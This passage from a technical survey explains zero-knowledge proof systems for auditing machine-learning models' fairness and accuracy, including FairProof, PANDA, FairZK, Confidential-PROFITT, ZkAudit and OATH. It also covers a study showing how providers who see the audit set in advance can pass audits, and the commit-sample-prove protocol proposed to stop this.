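A more serious problem is that the published pseudocode takes the smallest distance over the values of the protected attribute but never checks that the decision is the same for all of them. With the 2-point deduction for group B, the applicant at $(0.2,\,0.1)$ scores 1 point in group A and is approved, but would score −1 in group B and be declined. Both points are 0.2 from the line, so the procedure would again report 0.2. No value of $\varepsilon$ is valid here, not even zero, because her group alone would change the decision.

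The paper's formal definition of soundness rules out such a certificate, but none of the listed checks enforces that part of the definition. A simple fix would be for the provider to also prove that the network gives the applicant the same decision for every value of the protected attribute.

As in the ten-applicant example, true answers can reveal the model. Suppose the lender approved two customers who know that its rule has the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2\ge 0$. One is at $(1,\,0.5)$ with a certificate of 1, and the other is at $(0,\,1)$ with a certificate of 0.8. The second certificate implies that $w_2$ is 0.8 times the length of the weight vector, and the first then implies that $w_1$ is 0.6 times that length. Together, the two customers know the whole decision rule. A network with many regions would take far more queries to reconstruct, but a provider might still want to round $\varepsilon$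 down before reporting it.

Yadav and colleagues chose certificates for individuals partly because statistical audits by third parties depend heavily on the reference dataset. FairProof avoids this dependence. Luck and colleagues class it as resistant to providers that prepare a model for a known audit set, since it doesn't use one. They also class it as a continuous check, which has to run throughout deployment.

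FairProof's drawback is that it provides no assessment of the model before the first customer applies. A regulator could request certificates for hypothetical applicants before launch, but someone would have to choose those applicants. A customer's certificate also doesn't cover the next customer or measure how often the model approves each group.

### PANDA and larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) has since made this kind of certificate feasible for much larger networks. Its system, PANDA, avoids the search through regions. The parties fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the provider proves that no change of at most $\varepsilon$ in any feature alters the decision. This robustness guarantee becomes a fairness guarantee if the provider repeats the proof for each value of the protected attribute and shows that the decisions agree.

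PANDA builds on CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. Combining these lines layer by layer gives upper and lower limits on the network's final outputs. Finding good lines takes a lot of searching, but the provider can do this outside the proof and then prove only that the lines are valid. Even for a curved function such as the sigmoid, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

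PANDA's computation grows polynomially with the number of neurons, not exponentially. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, proving took just under four minutes with ReLU neurons and about five and a half with sigmoid or tanh neurons, which FairProof cannot handle. Verification took between 10 and 14 seconds. Zhong and colleagues also ran both systems on FairProof's Adult network for one test case. PANDA took 34.89 seconds, about half FairProof's time, but its 4-megabyte proof was larger and slower to verify.

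In exchange for this speed, PANDA may be unable to certify a decision that is in fact robust, because its straight lines leave room for outputs that the network can never produce. Some such compromise is hard to avoid. Determining exactly whether a decision is robust is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. The experiments don't show how often PANDA misses a true claim, since Zhong and colleagues tested only cases that CROWN had already certified, all of which PANDA confirmed.

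The prototype falls short of a working audit in two other ways. The proof applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers, and the team checked the effect of rounding only by experiment. The code used for the timings also omits the steps that hide the weights. The team expects those steps to add only a small constant factor to the proving time.

### FairZK and the gap between groups

A regulator is more likely to ask about groups than about one applicant. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) set out to bound the demographic parity gap for everyone the model might judge. Yupeng Zhang, who co-designed the 2020 decision-tree protocol, also worked on FAIRZK.

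The weights alone can't settle the matter. Unless a model treats everybody alike, one can always imagine a population in which group A contains all the people it approves and group B all those it declines. FairZK therefore also needs some aggregate information about the population. For each feature $i$ it uses two numbers:

- $g_i$, the difference between the two groups' averages
- $r_i$, the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group

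The simplest case is logistic regression, which computes a raw score $w\cdot x$ and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped sigmoid function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than $L=0.25$. If the groups' average raw scores differ by $|w\cdot g|$, this difference can contribute at most $L|w\cdot g|$ to the gap in the final outputs. But the sigmoid is curved, so two groups with equal average raw scores can still have different average outputs if one group is more spread out. Allowing for the worst possible spread in both groups gives

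$$\text{gap}\;\le\; L\,|w\cdot g|\;+\;2L\sum_i |w_i|\,r_i .$$

The lender's rule has $w=(3,4)$. Suppose group A's averages are higher by 0.2 for income and 0.1 for savings, and nobody is more than 2 standard deviations from their group's average on either feature. Then $w\cdot g=0.6+0.4=1$ and $\sum_i|w_i|r_i=6+8=14$, so the bound is

$$0.25\times 1+0.5\times 14=7.25.$$

A gap between two rates can't exceed 1, so a proof of this bound would give the auditor no information. Almost all of the bound comes from the spread, and it would still be 7 even if the two groups had identical averages.

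For a deep network, the provider carries both quantities forward through the layers. Let $W_\ell$ be the weight matrix of layer $\ell$, $g^\ell$ the difference between the groups' average outputs there, and $r^\ell$ the limit on the spread of that layer's inputs to its neurons. Then

$$\lVert g^\ell\rVert\le L\,\lVert W_\ell\rVert\,\lVert g^{\ell-1}\rVert+2L\,\lVert r^\ell\rVert,\qquad r^\ell = L\,|W_\ell|\,r^{\ell-1},$$

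starting from the population's $g$ and from $r^1=|W_1|\,r$. Here $|W_\ell|$ is the matrix with every minus sign removed, and $\lVert W_\ell\rVert$ is its spectral norm before that removal, the greatest factor by which $W_\ell$ can stretch a vector. Each layer assumes the worst about the one before. Positive and negative weights that would cancel out in practice all add to the bound, and the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

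### Proving the bound

The provider must prove that it used the committed weights and took their absolute values correctly, that it has the right spectral norm for every layer, and that it combined these numbers as the formula requires. Proving the spectral norms takes nearly all the time.

The spectral norm of $W$ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $WW^T$. Computing eigenvalues inside a circuit would take about $F^3$ steps for an $F\times F$ matrix, so the provider computes them outside and commits to all of them and their eigenvectors. The proof then checks that these reproduce $WW^T$ up to a small rounding error, which takes only about $F^2$ steps.

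A dishonest provider might leave out the largest eigenvalue and list a smaller one twice. To prevent this, the proof also checks that the eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, which is impossible if one of them appears twice. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this approach was an estimated 1,045 times faster than proving the whole eigenvalue computation with general-purpose software.

Zhang and colleagues compared FairZK with the direct method of proving the model's inference for every person in a dataset and then computing the gap. Both ran on one core of a laptop.

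| Dataset | Model | Proving every inference | FairZK | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression | 5.37 s | 0.003 s | 1,789 times |
| Adult | three-layer network | 40.28 s | 0.47 s | 86 times |
| Compas | two-layer network | 1.73 s | 0.16 s | 11 times |
| German Credit | two-layer network | 0.87 s | 0.28 s | 3.1 times |

The advantage is smallest for German Credit because that dataset covers only 1,000 people. FairZK's proving time depends on the model, not on how many people the model is applied to.

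The largest network had seven layers and 47.3 million parameters. Proving its bound took 343 seconds and verifying it took 15.8 seconds, with a proof of 1,175 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving inferences one by one for a network of similar size would take 6,227 days, or about 17 years. They trained their network on the Adult data, but acknowledge that it is far too big for that dataset and that they built it only to test the system's speed.

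### Where the aggregates come from

FairZK requires choosing $g$ and $r$ instead of a test set. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from official statistics, such as the US Census Bureau's income figures. This could work for group averages, but it is harder for $r$, which depends on the most extreme person in each group, so one very high income would inflate the bound for everyone. A lender's model may also use features that no census records, such as missed payments, and the people who apply for loans may differ from the general population.

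Their alternative is to compute the aggregates from a private dataset. The data owner, who may be a third party, commits to the data and proves that the aggregates follow from it. As with pvCNN's test images, the provider never sees the records. Proving the aggregates took 13.6 seconds for Adult. For logistic regression, this was longer than the 5.4 seconds needed to prove every inference, but for the deep networks the total was still lower than with the direct method. The auditor still has to trust whoever collected the records. In the experiments, the aggregates came directly from the datasets used to test the models.

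### Scores too high to limit the gap

The hand-worked bound of 7.25 is not unusually bad. Zhang and colleagues trained three logistic regressions and three deep networks on each dataset, with different degrees of correction for unfairness. All 18 bounds were above 1. The lowest was 1.17, for a logistic regression with a true gap of 0.048. The deep networks did much worse:

| Dataset | Gap, least fair network | Bound | Gap, fairest network | Bound |
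|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.138 | 98.37 | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| German Credit | 0.087 | 2,021.59 | 0.014 | 301.22 |
| Compas | 0.249 | 172.99 | 0.000 | 9.95 |

The fairest Compas network had no measurable gap, but its proof could not rule out a gap of 1. An auditor who required a bound of 0.1 would have rejected all of these models.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tight bounds remain an open problem, and they propose using the number as a relative score. Within each dataset, fairer models got lower scores. Scores are not comparable across datasets, since the worst German Credit network had a much smaller gap than the worst Compas network but a score almost twelve times as high. They therefore suggest adjusting scores for the number and size of the layers, or publishing reference scores from open models with the same architecture. Even within one architecture, the score is a rough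 guide. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007 between two of the networks, while the score fell only from 56.99 to 54.79. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that it was unclear what the scores mean for a model's fairness.

A provider could also improve its score without changing any decisions. If the lender divides both weights by 100, the rule becomes $0.03x_1+0.04x_2\ge 0$, which approves exactly the same people. The bound falls from 7.25 to 0.0725, but the rule could still approve all of group A and none of group B. This happens if everyone in group A is at $(0.1,\,0.05)$ and everyone in group B is at $(-0.1,\,-0.05)$, which fits the stated aggregates.

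The bound is still correct, but it limits the gap between the groups' average outputs, which are now all close to one half. This gap equals the gap in approval rates only if the lender approves each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the model's output. Most lenders would use a fixed cut-off. The same trick works on a deep network if the provider shrinks the last layer's weights, as far as the precision of the circuit's numbers allows. Adjusting for the number and size of the layers would not detect this, so an auditor would also have to fix the scale of the weights, or else measure approval rates on actual decisions.

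*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, an MIT student project by Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), takes that second route for individual fairness. It compares the decisions on pairs of similar customers who actually applied. This works for models without ReLU neurons but covers only the pairs that occur among the applicants.

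## Group fairness proved on training data and live queries in Confidential-PROFITT and OATH

FairZK tried to bound the gap between two groups without running the model on anyone's data, but its bounds were too loose to be useful. A tighter result requires records of individual people. Confidential-PROFITT uses records from the provider's training data, and OATH uses those of customers who apply once the model is in service.

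### A limit on each split

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) is also designed to avoid depending on an auditor's choice of test cases. It enforces fairness while training decision trees.

A learning algorithm builds a decision tree from the top down. At each node it tries many possible tests and usually keeps the one with the highest information gain, which is how much a test reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. Confidential-PROFITT also limits how much a test can reduce uncertainty about the protected attribute.

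Suppose 100 applicants reach a node, half from group A and half from group B, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about an applicant's group. A test on postcode sends 40 members of group A and 10 of group B to the left. Each branch is then 80 per cent one group, so the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits and the gain is 0.28 bits. A test on income that sends 27 members of A and 23 of B to the left gains only 0.005 bits. With a limit of 0.01 bits, the algorithm may split on income but not on postcode. If the left branch meant approval and the right branch refusal, the postcode split would produce a demographic parity gap of 0.6, and the income split a gap of 0.08.

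In a deeper tree the gains add up, but they can't exceed the limit $\gamma$ times the number of levels $h$. For two groups of equal size, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns this into a ceiling on the gap in the training data:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{dp}}\le\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot h\gamma}.$$

With five levels, the gap is at most 0.26 if the limit is 0.01 bits, and at most 0.083 if it is 0.001 bits. Shamsabadi and colleagues found in experiments that limiting the gain at each node makes the final tree less unfair. It can also make the tree less accurate, since the test that best separates the groups may also be the best predictor of repayment.

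To obtain a certificate, the provider trains the tree privately and commits to both the tree and the training data. It then proves that every training point follows its correct path through the tree, and that the split at each node on those paths stays within the limit. The check needs only the number of people from each group who reach each node, so the proof doesn't have to repeat the search for good splits.

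The same circuit could count approvals and prove the exact gap between groups in the training data. The limit on each node is stricter in one respect, because it also rules out a tree that favours group A in one branch and group B in another so that the two biases cancel out overall.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on the Compas, Communities and Crime, Default Credit and Adult datasets. The provider could certify a tree in under two minutes for either demographic parity or equalized odds. They also extended the method to ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees.

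Later systems cover more models and more kinds of auditor. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* (2024) describes proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the provider. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of correct training for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a fairness audit of a 100-tree XGBoost model on 10,000 records took 42 seconds to prove and 2 seconds to verify.

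### The provider supplies the training data

A Confidential-PROFITT certificate is of little use unless the provider commits to its true training data. The commitment can't show that the records describe real people or that the provider left nobody out.

The lender that wanted to split on postcode could commit to 100 invented applicants, with 25 members of each group on each side of the split. The gain would be zero and the tree would pass. Luck and colleagues, who include designers of both Confidential-PROFITT and OATH, rate Confidential-PROFITT as not resistant to forged training data. A bank could prove that each record came from a credit bureau's list, which would exclude invented people, but it could still choose which real people to include.

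The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) presented training-time certification as a way to avoid auditors' unrepresentative test sets. This helps if the auditor is careless and the provider is honest, but it also lets a dishonest provider choose the data for its own audit. The institute added that the researchers were also working on certificates for data collection and deployment.

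### ZkAudit

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to every training example, uses a public source of random numbers to fix the order of training, and proves each adjustment in turn. The provider then publishes a commitment to the final weights. Auditors can request a fairness gap or any other function, and anyone can check the proof of the answer in about 10 milliseconds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried audits for copyrighted training material and for censorship by a recommender system, as well as counterfactual audits, which ask what would have happened under different conditions. The computing cost could be as low as $10 for a simple film recommender and $108 for an image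 classifier.

Those prices are for small models. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest numerical precision tested and 328.3 seconds at the highest, and training needs many steps. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and, like Confidential-PROFITT, doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

### OATH's service phase

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, avoid this problem by measuring fairness on the customers the model actually judges. A provider could in principle prove every decision to every customer, but for a large image classifier each customer would wait about nine minutes. OATH postpones the proofs. While the model is in service, the parties only make a record that the provider can't alter later:

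1. The customer and the provider jointly generate a random string $r$, which settles any randomness in the model's decision.
2. The customer sends the application $q$ and signs $q$ and $r$ digitally.
3. The provider checks the signature, runs the model and returns the decision $o$, with its own signature on $q$, $r$ and $o$.
4. The customer checks that signature, hashes $q$, $r$ and $o$ together, and sends the hash to the auditor.

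The hash is a commitment, so the auditor learns nothing about the application. The auditor doesn't need to be online, because customers can post their hashes to a web server.

The signatures help the auditor resolve disputes. A customer who was refused a loan might send a false hash to make the provider look dishonest. The provider can then show the auditor the application the customer signed, although this reveals the customer's data. A customer with an honest complaint can likewise show the decision the provider signed.

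These steps take about a quarter of a second per customer, regardless of the model. They require little more communication than an ordinary online service, adding only two signatures, one hash and the exchange that generates $r$.

### The audit phase

At the audit, the provider commits to its own copy of all $N$ records. The circuit counts the applicants in each group, $N_A$ and $N_B$, and the approvals in each, then checks that the demographic parity gap is within the public limit. Counting is easy to prove, so this step can cover every record.

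So far the provider could have written anything into its records, so the auditor draws a random sample of $\nu$ records from each group. For each sampled record, the provider proves that the certified model gives decision $o$ on application $q$, and that the record matches the hash the customer sent. The auditor sees which hashes are in the sample and how many customers belong to each group, but not the applications.

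*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of OATH, calls this a "cut-and-choose" style protocol, in which one party prepares many items and the other inspects a random selection.

### Why a fixed number of checks is enough

If the provider falsifies a share $p$ of one group's records, each random check misses the fraud with probability $1-p$. The chance that $\nu$ checks all miss it is at most

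$$(1-p)^{\nu}.$$

The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula. If 1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 1,000 checks all miss them is about 1 in 23,000, whether the group has 100,000 members or 100 million.

The auditor cares about fraud that changes the gap. Flipping one decision in group A changes that group's approval rate by $1/N_A$, so falsifying a share $p_A$ of its records changes the rate by at most $p_A$. The same holds for group B. To move the gap by $\varepsilon$, the provider needs $p_A+p_B\ge\varepsilon$, which means it must falsify at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the records in one of the groups. Its chance of escaping is therefore at most

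$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

Franzese and colleagues recommend 7,600 checks in total, or 3,800 per group:

| False change in the gap | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 5 in a billion |
| 0.5 percentage points | 7 in 100,000 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 0.9% |

An auditor who accepted a 95 per cent chance of catching a change of 1 percentage point would need only 598 checks per group. Kang and colleagues needed 14,979 examples to measure accuracy to within 1 percentage point at the same confidence. Catching fraud takes fewer checks because an honest provider has no false records, so a single mismatch exposes a dishonest one.

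Sampling each group separately matters when one group is small. If group B makes up 1 per cent of a million customers, a plain random sample of 7,600 would include about 76 of them, and a provider that falsified 5 per cent of group B's decisions would escape detection about 2 per cent of the time. With 3,800 checks in group B, the chance of escaping would be practically zero.

The 2024 proof, however, treats changing a customer's recorded group like changing a decision, which is wrong when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose group A has 990,000 customers, of whom 60 per cent were approved, and group B has 10,000, of whom 50 per cent were. The provider relabels 200 refused members of group B as members of group A. Group B's approval rate rises to 51 per cent, while group A's hardly changes, so the gap shrinks by about 1 percentage point. But the false records are now among group A's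 990,200 records, and 3,800 checks there have a 46 per cent chance of missing them all, whereas the formula would give a chance of about 3 in a billion.

According to Rathi and colleagues, customers in the later version commit to their protected attributes as well as their applications, and the audit checks the attributes. This would stop the relabelling if the check covers every record and not just the sample.

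Even without relabelling, spot checks protect group rates better than individuals. If the provider gave false decisions to ten people in a group of 500,000, 3,800 checks would have only about a 7 per cent chance of catching any of them. A customer who wants certainty about her own decision still needs a proof of inference.

### What it costs

Franzese and colleagues compared OATH with earlier methods for a million customers, using 7,600 checks. They ran the smallest network on a laptop and estimated the other times from Mystique, an existing system for proving inference. The table gives the total computing time on one machine.

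| Model | Parameters | Earlier method | Time with earlier method | Time with OATH | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 130 | FairProof | 10 years | 2.8 days | 1,343 times |
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | proof for every decision | 68 days | 4 days | 17 times |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | proof for every decision | 10.6 years | 73 days | 52 times |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | proof for every decision | 17 years | 116 days | 53 times |

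The 1,343-fold figure compares FairProof, which gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness, with OATH, which gives the auditor a single result about group fairness. The other three rows better show how much spot-checking saves.

For a simple logistic regression, the audit takes about 83 minutes, mostly to show that the sampled records match the customers' hashes. For large networks, proving the model's decisions takes most of the time.

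The 2024 version also includes a certification phase before launch, which takes more than half of the computing time for ResNet-101. There, the provider sets a separate cut-off score for each group to narrow the gap on a dataset it chooses, then proves that the resulting gap is within the limit. A lender might not be allowed to do this, because it applies different rules to different groups. A dishonest provider could also choose an easy dataset, but the later audit would expose a gap among real customers. Rathi and colleagues describe the revised protocol as having only the service and audit phases.

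### Who must not collude

OATH assumes that the provider, the auditor and the customers don't collude. The paper considers this reasonable because severe legal penalties deter collusion between companies and regulators. It also assumes that customers describe themselves truthfully and that an outside identity check keeps out fake customers.

Without the identity check, if the model approved 60 per cent of group A and 5,000 of 10,000 applicants in group B, the provider could close the gap by inventing 2,500 well-qualified applicants in group B. The certified model would really approve them, and their hashes would match, so every other check would pass.

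An auditor colluding with the provider could do even more harm. OATH's proofs depend on secret keys that the auditor holds, and a provider that knew those keys could prove false statements. Customers therefore have to trust the auditor, whereas they could check a ZkAudit proof themselves.

OATH also requires customers to tell the provider which group they belong to, and hiding this would take secure multi-party computation.

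### Measures that work on live queries

OATH can test equalized odds as well as demographic parity, but a lender would lack some of the outcome data that equalized odds requires. The lender learns within a few years whether an approved borrower repaid, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have, so it can't calculate the false-negative rate without guessing.

Rathi and colleagues extended the audit to a measure that avoids this difficulty. For each real application, the provider also runs the model on a copy with only the protected attribute changed, and proves that both decisions are the same. This supplies the check missing from FairProof's pseudocode, at least for people who apply. For a million customers, it takes a million comparisons, while comparing every pair of similar customers would mean examining about 500 billion pairs. But the provider must commit to all the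 altered applications and prove that it made them correctly. The test also misses indirect discrimination, since a model could ignore sex but rely on a feature that closely tracks it.

### Before launch or after the decisions

A certificate based on training data can keep an unfair model from being used, but the model's results may not stay fair when the applicants change. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000, and 60 per cent of each group in the training data earned that much. If the lender later advertises to students, and the share falls to 40 per cent among new applicants in group B but stays at 60 per cent in group A, the gap in approval rates becomes 0.2. The certificate remains valid because it covers only the training data.

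An audit of live queries would find that gap whether it came from a change in the population or from dishonest training data, so Luck and colleagues rate OATH as resistant to forged data, provided the audits continue throughout deployment. But live records leave out anyone who didn't apply, so a lender could keep its measured gap small by advertising in group B only to people it expected to approve.

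The main disadvantage of a live audit is the delay in detecting unfairness. If 10,000 members of group B apply each month and their approval rate is 5 percentage points lower than the limit allows, a monthly audit would detect this after about 500 extra refusals. More frequent audits would shorten the delay, but each needs a new set of checks. For ResNet-101, proving 7,600 decisions takes about 47 days on one machine, so a monthly audit would require more than one machine or a smaller sample.

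## The 2026 study of audits passed by models that fail on new data

A live audit finds unfairness only after it has harmed customers, so a regulator will usually want a test before launch as well. That test has to use a finite audit set, and future customers can rely on the result only if the model treats them as it treated the test cases. Luck and colleagues found that when the provider knows the audit set in advance, a model can pass a sound audit and then fail on most new cases. They proved that changing the order of the audit prevents this.

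### One dataset and the population behind it

Let $\mathcal D$ stand for the population of cases the model will meet, so that drawing from $\mathcal D$ means picking one such case at random. An accuracy proof establishes that the committed model $h$ meets the limit on audit set $S$:

$$\hat\ell_S(h)\le t.$$

The auditor wants to know something else, namely whether the true error rate is low:

$$\ell(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}[h(x)\ne y]\le t.$$

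For a general test $f$, the proof establishes $f(h,S)=1$ for one particular $S$. The auditor wants to know that $f(h,S')=1$ with high probability for a new set $S'$ drawn from $\mathcal D$. Soundness doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns a fixed statement $(c,S)$ that specifies the dataset. The model's error rates on $S$ and on $\mathcal D$ will usually be close if the provider builds the model without knowledge of $S$, but a provider that sees $S$ first can make them differ by as much as it likes.

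Luck and colleagues ran their tests on six datasets that are common in fairness research: ACSEmployment, Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit, and Communities and Crime. The audit set held 1,000 cases (500 for German Credit), and another 30 per cent of the data served as fresh cases. A provider that knew the audit data before committing to a model could pass with over 99 per cent accuracy, even though the model was right on fewer than 30 per cent of fresh cases, which is worse than random guessing.

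Fairness audits failed in the same way. On three of the datasets, the demographic parity gap between men and women was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1 on fresh data. In a version of the insurance example, run on ACSEmployment, the model's denial rate looked normal in the audit, but the model denied nearly everyone else. A provider who knew only a small fraction of the audit set could still mislead the auditor.

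Most of these experiments used decision trees. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the effect was smaller. On ACSEmployment, certified networks averaged 88.8 per cent accuracy on the audit data and 69.8 per cent on fresh data, which is still a large gap.

### Why a proof of training does not help

An auditor might respond by asking for a second proof, that the provider trained the model properly. The full statement would then be

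$$\hat\ell_S(h)\le t\quad\text{and}\quad h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}}),$$

where $S_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the committed training data. But the provider chooses $S_{\mathrm{train}}$. In the study it followed the standard training procedure exactly, so this proof would have been valid too. The dishonesty was in the data, and it came before any step that the proofs cover.

The auditor could also demand proof that the training data resemble the audit data. Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spreads. The tests flagged none of the dishonest datasets, even at the usual 5 per cent level, where they wrongly flag about one honest dataset in 20. The team also proved that the same weakness affects a broad class of tests, those that depend only on the share of records in each range of values and barely change when one record is added.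 Some other test might work, though Luck and colleagues think it unlikely.

### Commit, sample, prove

Their remedy leaves the training data alone and changes when the provider learns the test cases:

1. The provider computes $c=\mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho)$ and sends $c$ to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws $n$ cases independently from $\mathcal D$ and sends them to the provider as $S$.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that it knows an $h$ and a $\rho$ that open $c$, and that $f(h,S)=1$.
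4. The auditor accepts or rejects the model behind $c$.

The vulnerable audits follow the same steps, except that the provider sees $S$ before it commits. The order also matters for open models, even though their owners can publish the weights and need neither the commitment nor the secrecy.

Suppose a provider commits to a model that is right on 30 per cent of cases, and the auditor then draws 20 fresh cases. The chance that the model gets all 20 correct is $0.3^{20}$, or about 3 in 100 billion. The order matters because the provider cannot tailor the model to cases that the auditor has not yet drawn, so cheating in training does not improve those odds.

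More generally, let $\gamma$ be a margin for sampling error. For any model fixed before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}\big[\,|\hat\ell_S(h)-\ell(h)|\ge\gamma\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\gamma^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this bound is about 1 in 1,500. If the provider can look at $S$ before picking from $K$ candidate models, the chance that at least one candidate has a misleading score can be up to $K$ times as large. With 1,500 candidates, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, and even a small decision tree has far more than 1,500 possible settings.

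### What the auditor can conclude

A finite sample can't distinguish a true error rate of 5.0 per cent from one of 5.1 per cent, so no protocol of this kind can guarantee that every model over the limit $t$ will fail. Luck and colleagues therefore define a relaxed form of soundness with a buffer zone. The auditor sets the pass mark on the sample at $t+\gamma$. A model whose true error rate is at most $t$ passes with high probability, and one whose true error rate is above $t+2\gamma$ fails with high probability. Models in between may pass or fail.

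For instance, with $t=5$ per cent and $\gamma=2$ points, the pass mark is 7 per cent and the auditor can rule out error rates above 9 per cent. A regulator who needs to rule out anything above 5 per cent would have to set $t$ at 1 per cent. An honest provider's model with a true error rate of 3 per cent would then fail about half the time.

Demographic parity needs a wider buffer because the auditor estimates two approval rates, and each may be off by $\gamma$. The pass mark becomes $t+2\gamma$ and the guarantee $t+4\gamma$. With a limit of 5 points and the same $\gamma$, passing the audit would rule out only gaps above 13 points. The error probability is at most $4e^{-2n_{\min}\gamma^2}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of cases from the smaller group, so a large audit set with few members of group B gives a weak guarantee.

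The main theorem applies to any test $f$ that has a small probability $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ of failing a good model on a fresh sample and a small probability $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$ of passing a model beyond the buffer zone. The protocol combines $f$ with an ordinary commitment scheme and an ordinary zero-knowledge proof whose knowledge error is $\kappa$. An honest provider with a good model fails with probability at most $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$, and the relaxed soundness error is at most $\kappa+p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$. The model stays hidden, although the strict definition of zero knowledge also requires $p_{\mathrm{fnr}}$ to be negligible.

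The proof is easy if only one model can possibly open $c$. The provider then fixes the model by sending $c$ before the sample $S$ is drawn, so a bad model passes with probability at most $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$. With practical commitments, many models may open the same $c$, so the proof must also rule out a provider choosing its model after seeing $S$.

To exclude this, the theorem's proof builds an extractor that runs the provider's program on a sample $S$ and recovers a model $h$. The extractor then rewinds the program to just after the commitment, gives it a new sample $S'$, and repeats this until it recovers a passing model $h'$. If $h'$ differs from $h$, the program has opened one commitment in two ways, which binding makes infeasible. If they are the same, $h$ was fixed before $S'$ was drawn, and a bad model passes a sample drawn after it was fixed with probability at most $p_{\mathrm{fpr}}$.

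### Nine earlier systems

Luck and colleagues then checked nine published systems for the same weakness. Six appeared in earlier sections. The other three are ezDPS, P2NIA and Confidential-DPproof. ezDPS proves the accuracy of support vector machines and similar classical models. In P2NIA, the provider gives the auditor an artificial dataset labeled with the model's decisions. Confidential-DPproof certifies that the provider trained with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person.

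| System | Property | Exposed? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 decision-tree protocol | accuracy | conditionally | allows public test data, with no rule on timing |
| zkCNN | accuracy | conditionally | allows public test data, with no rule on timing |
| ezDPS | accuracy | conditionally | allows public test data, with no rule on timing |
| Confidential-PROFITT | group fairness | yes | provider supplies the data |
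| P2NIA | group fairness | yes | provider supplies the data |
| Confidential-DPproof | private training | yes | provider supplies the data |
| Kang and colleagues' escrow protocol | accuracy | no | provider commits before it sees the test cases |
| FairProof | individual fairness | no | uses no audit set |
| OATH | group fairness | no | real customers supply the data |

Luck and colleagues stress that their results do not break the earlier cryptography. The 2020 decision-tree protocol, for example, guarantees that no provider can get a false accuracy figure accepted for a given tree and dataset. That guarantee held throughout the study, since the dishonest providers' models did score over 99 per cent on the audit data. The problem arises when people read the certificate as a claim about how the model will perform for future customers.

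The three accuracy systems marked "conditionally" can serve unchanged as step 3 of commit-sample-prove. Confidential-PROFITT is harder to repair. An auditor could replace the training data with fresh data, but the system also checks each split in the tree, and someone would have to work out whether those checks carry over to the population.

The new protocol doesn't help Confidential-DPproof, because the privacy guarantee concerns the training data themselves, which only the provider can supply. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the provider could prove that every record came from a different person. They leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

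The three resistant systems offer no formal guarantee about the population. Luck and colleagues' theorem suggests how to add one to the escrow protocol, but nobody has yet done the analysis with the protocol's deposits and withdrawals included.

### Cases from the auditor's own pool

Step 2 assumes that the auditor can draw samples from $\mathcal D$, which may be the hardest part of the protocol in practice. The simplest source is a private pool that the auditor has collected. Customers must trust the auditor not to leak the pool to the provider. They must also trust that the pool contains cases that resemble their own. The provider must trust the auditor not to pick unusually hard cases or attach wrong labels. The auditor must also collect new cases for each audit.

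Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, proved that this collecting is largely unavoidable. Let $g$ be the distance between claims the auditor should accept and claims it should reject. Unless the rate being audited is close to 0 or 1, the auditor needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh cases from the real population, however much the provider helps, but it has to evaluate only about $1/g$ of them itself. Leaving out constant factors, a $g$ of 2 percentage points means collecting 2,500 cases and evaluating 50.

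The saving matters most when a person has to judge each answer. The provider pays for most of the judging, and the auditor repeats a small part. The method still works when their judges disagree, as long as $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed throughout, which a commitment would enforce.

### A public beacon

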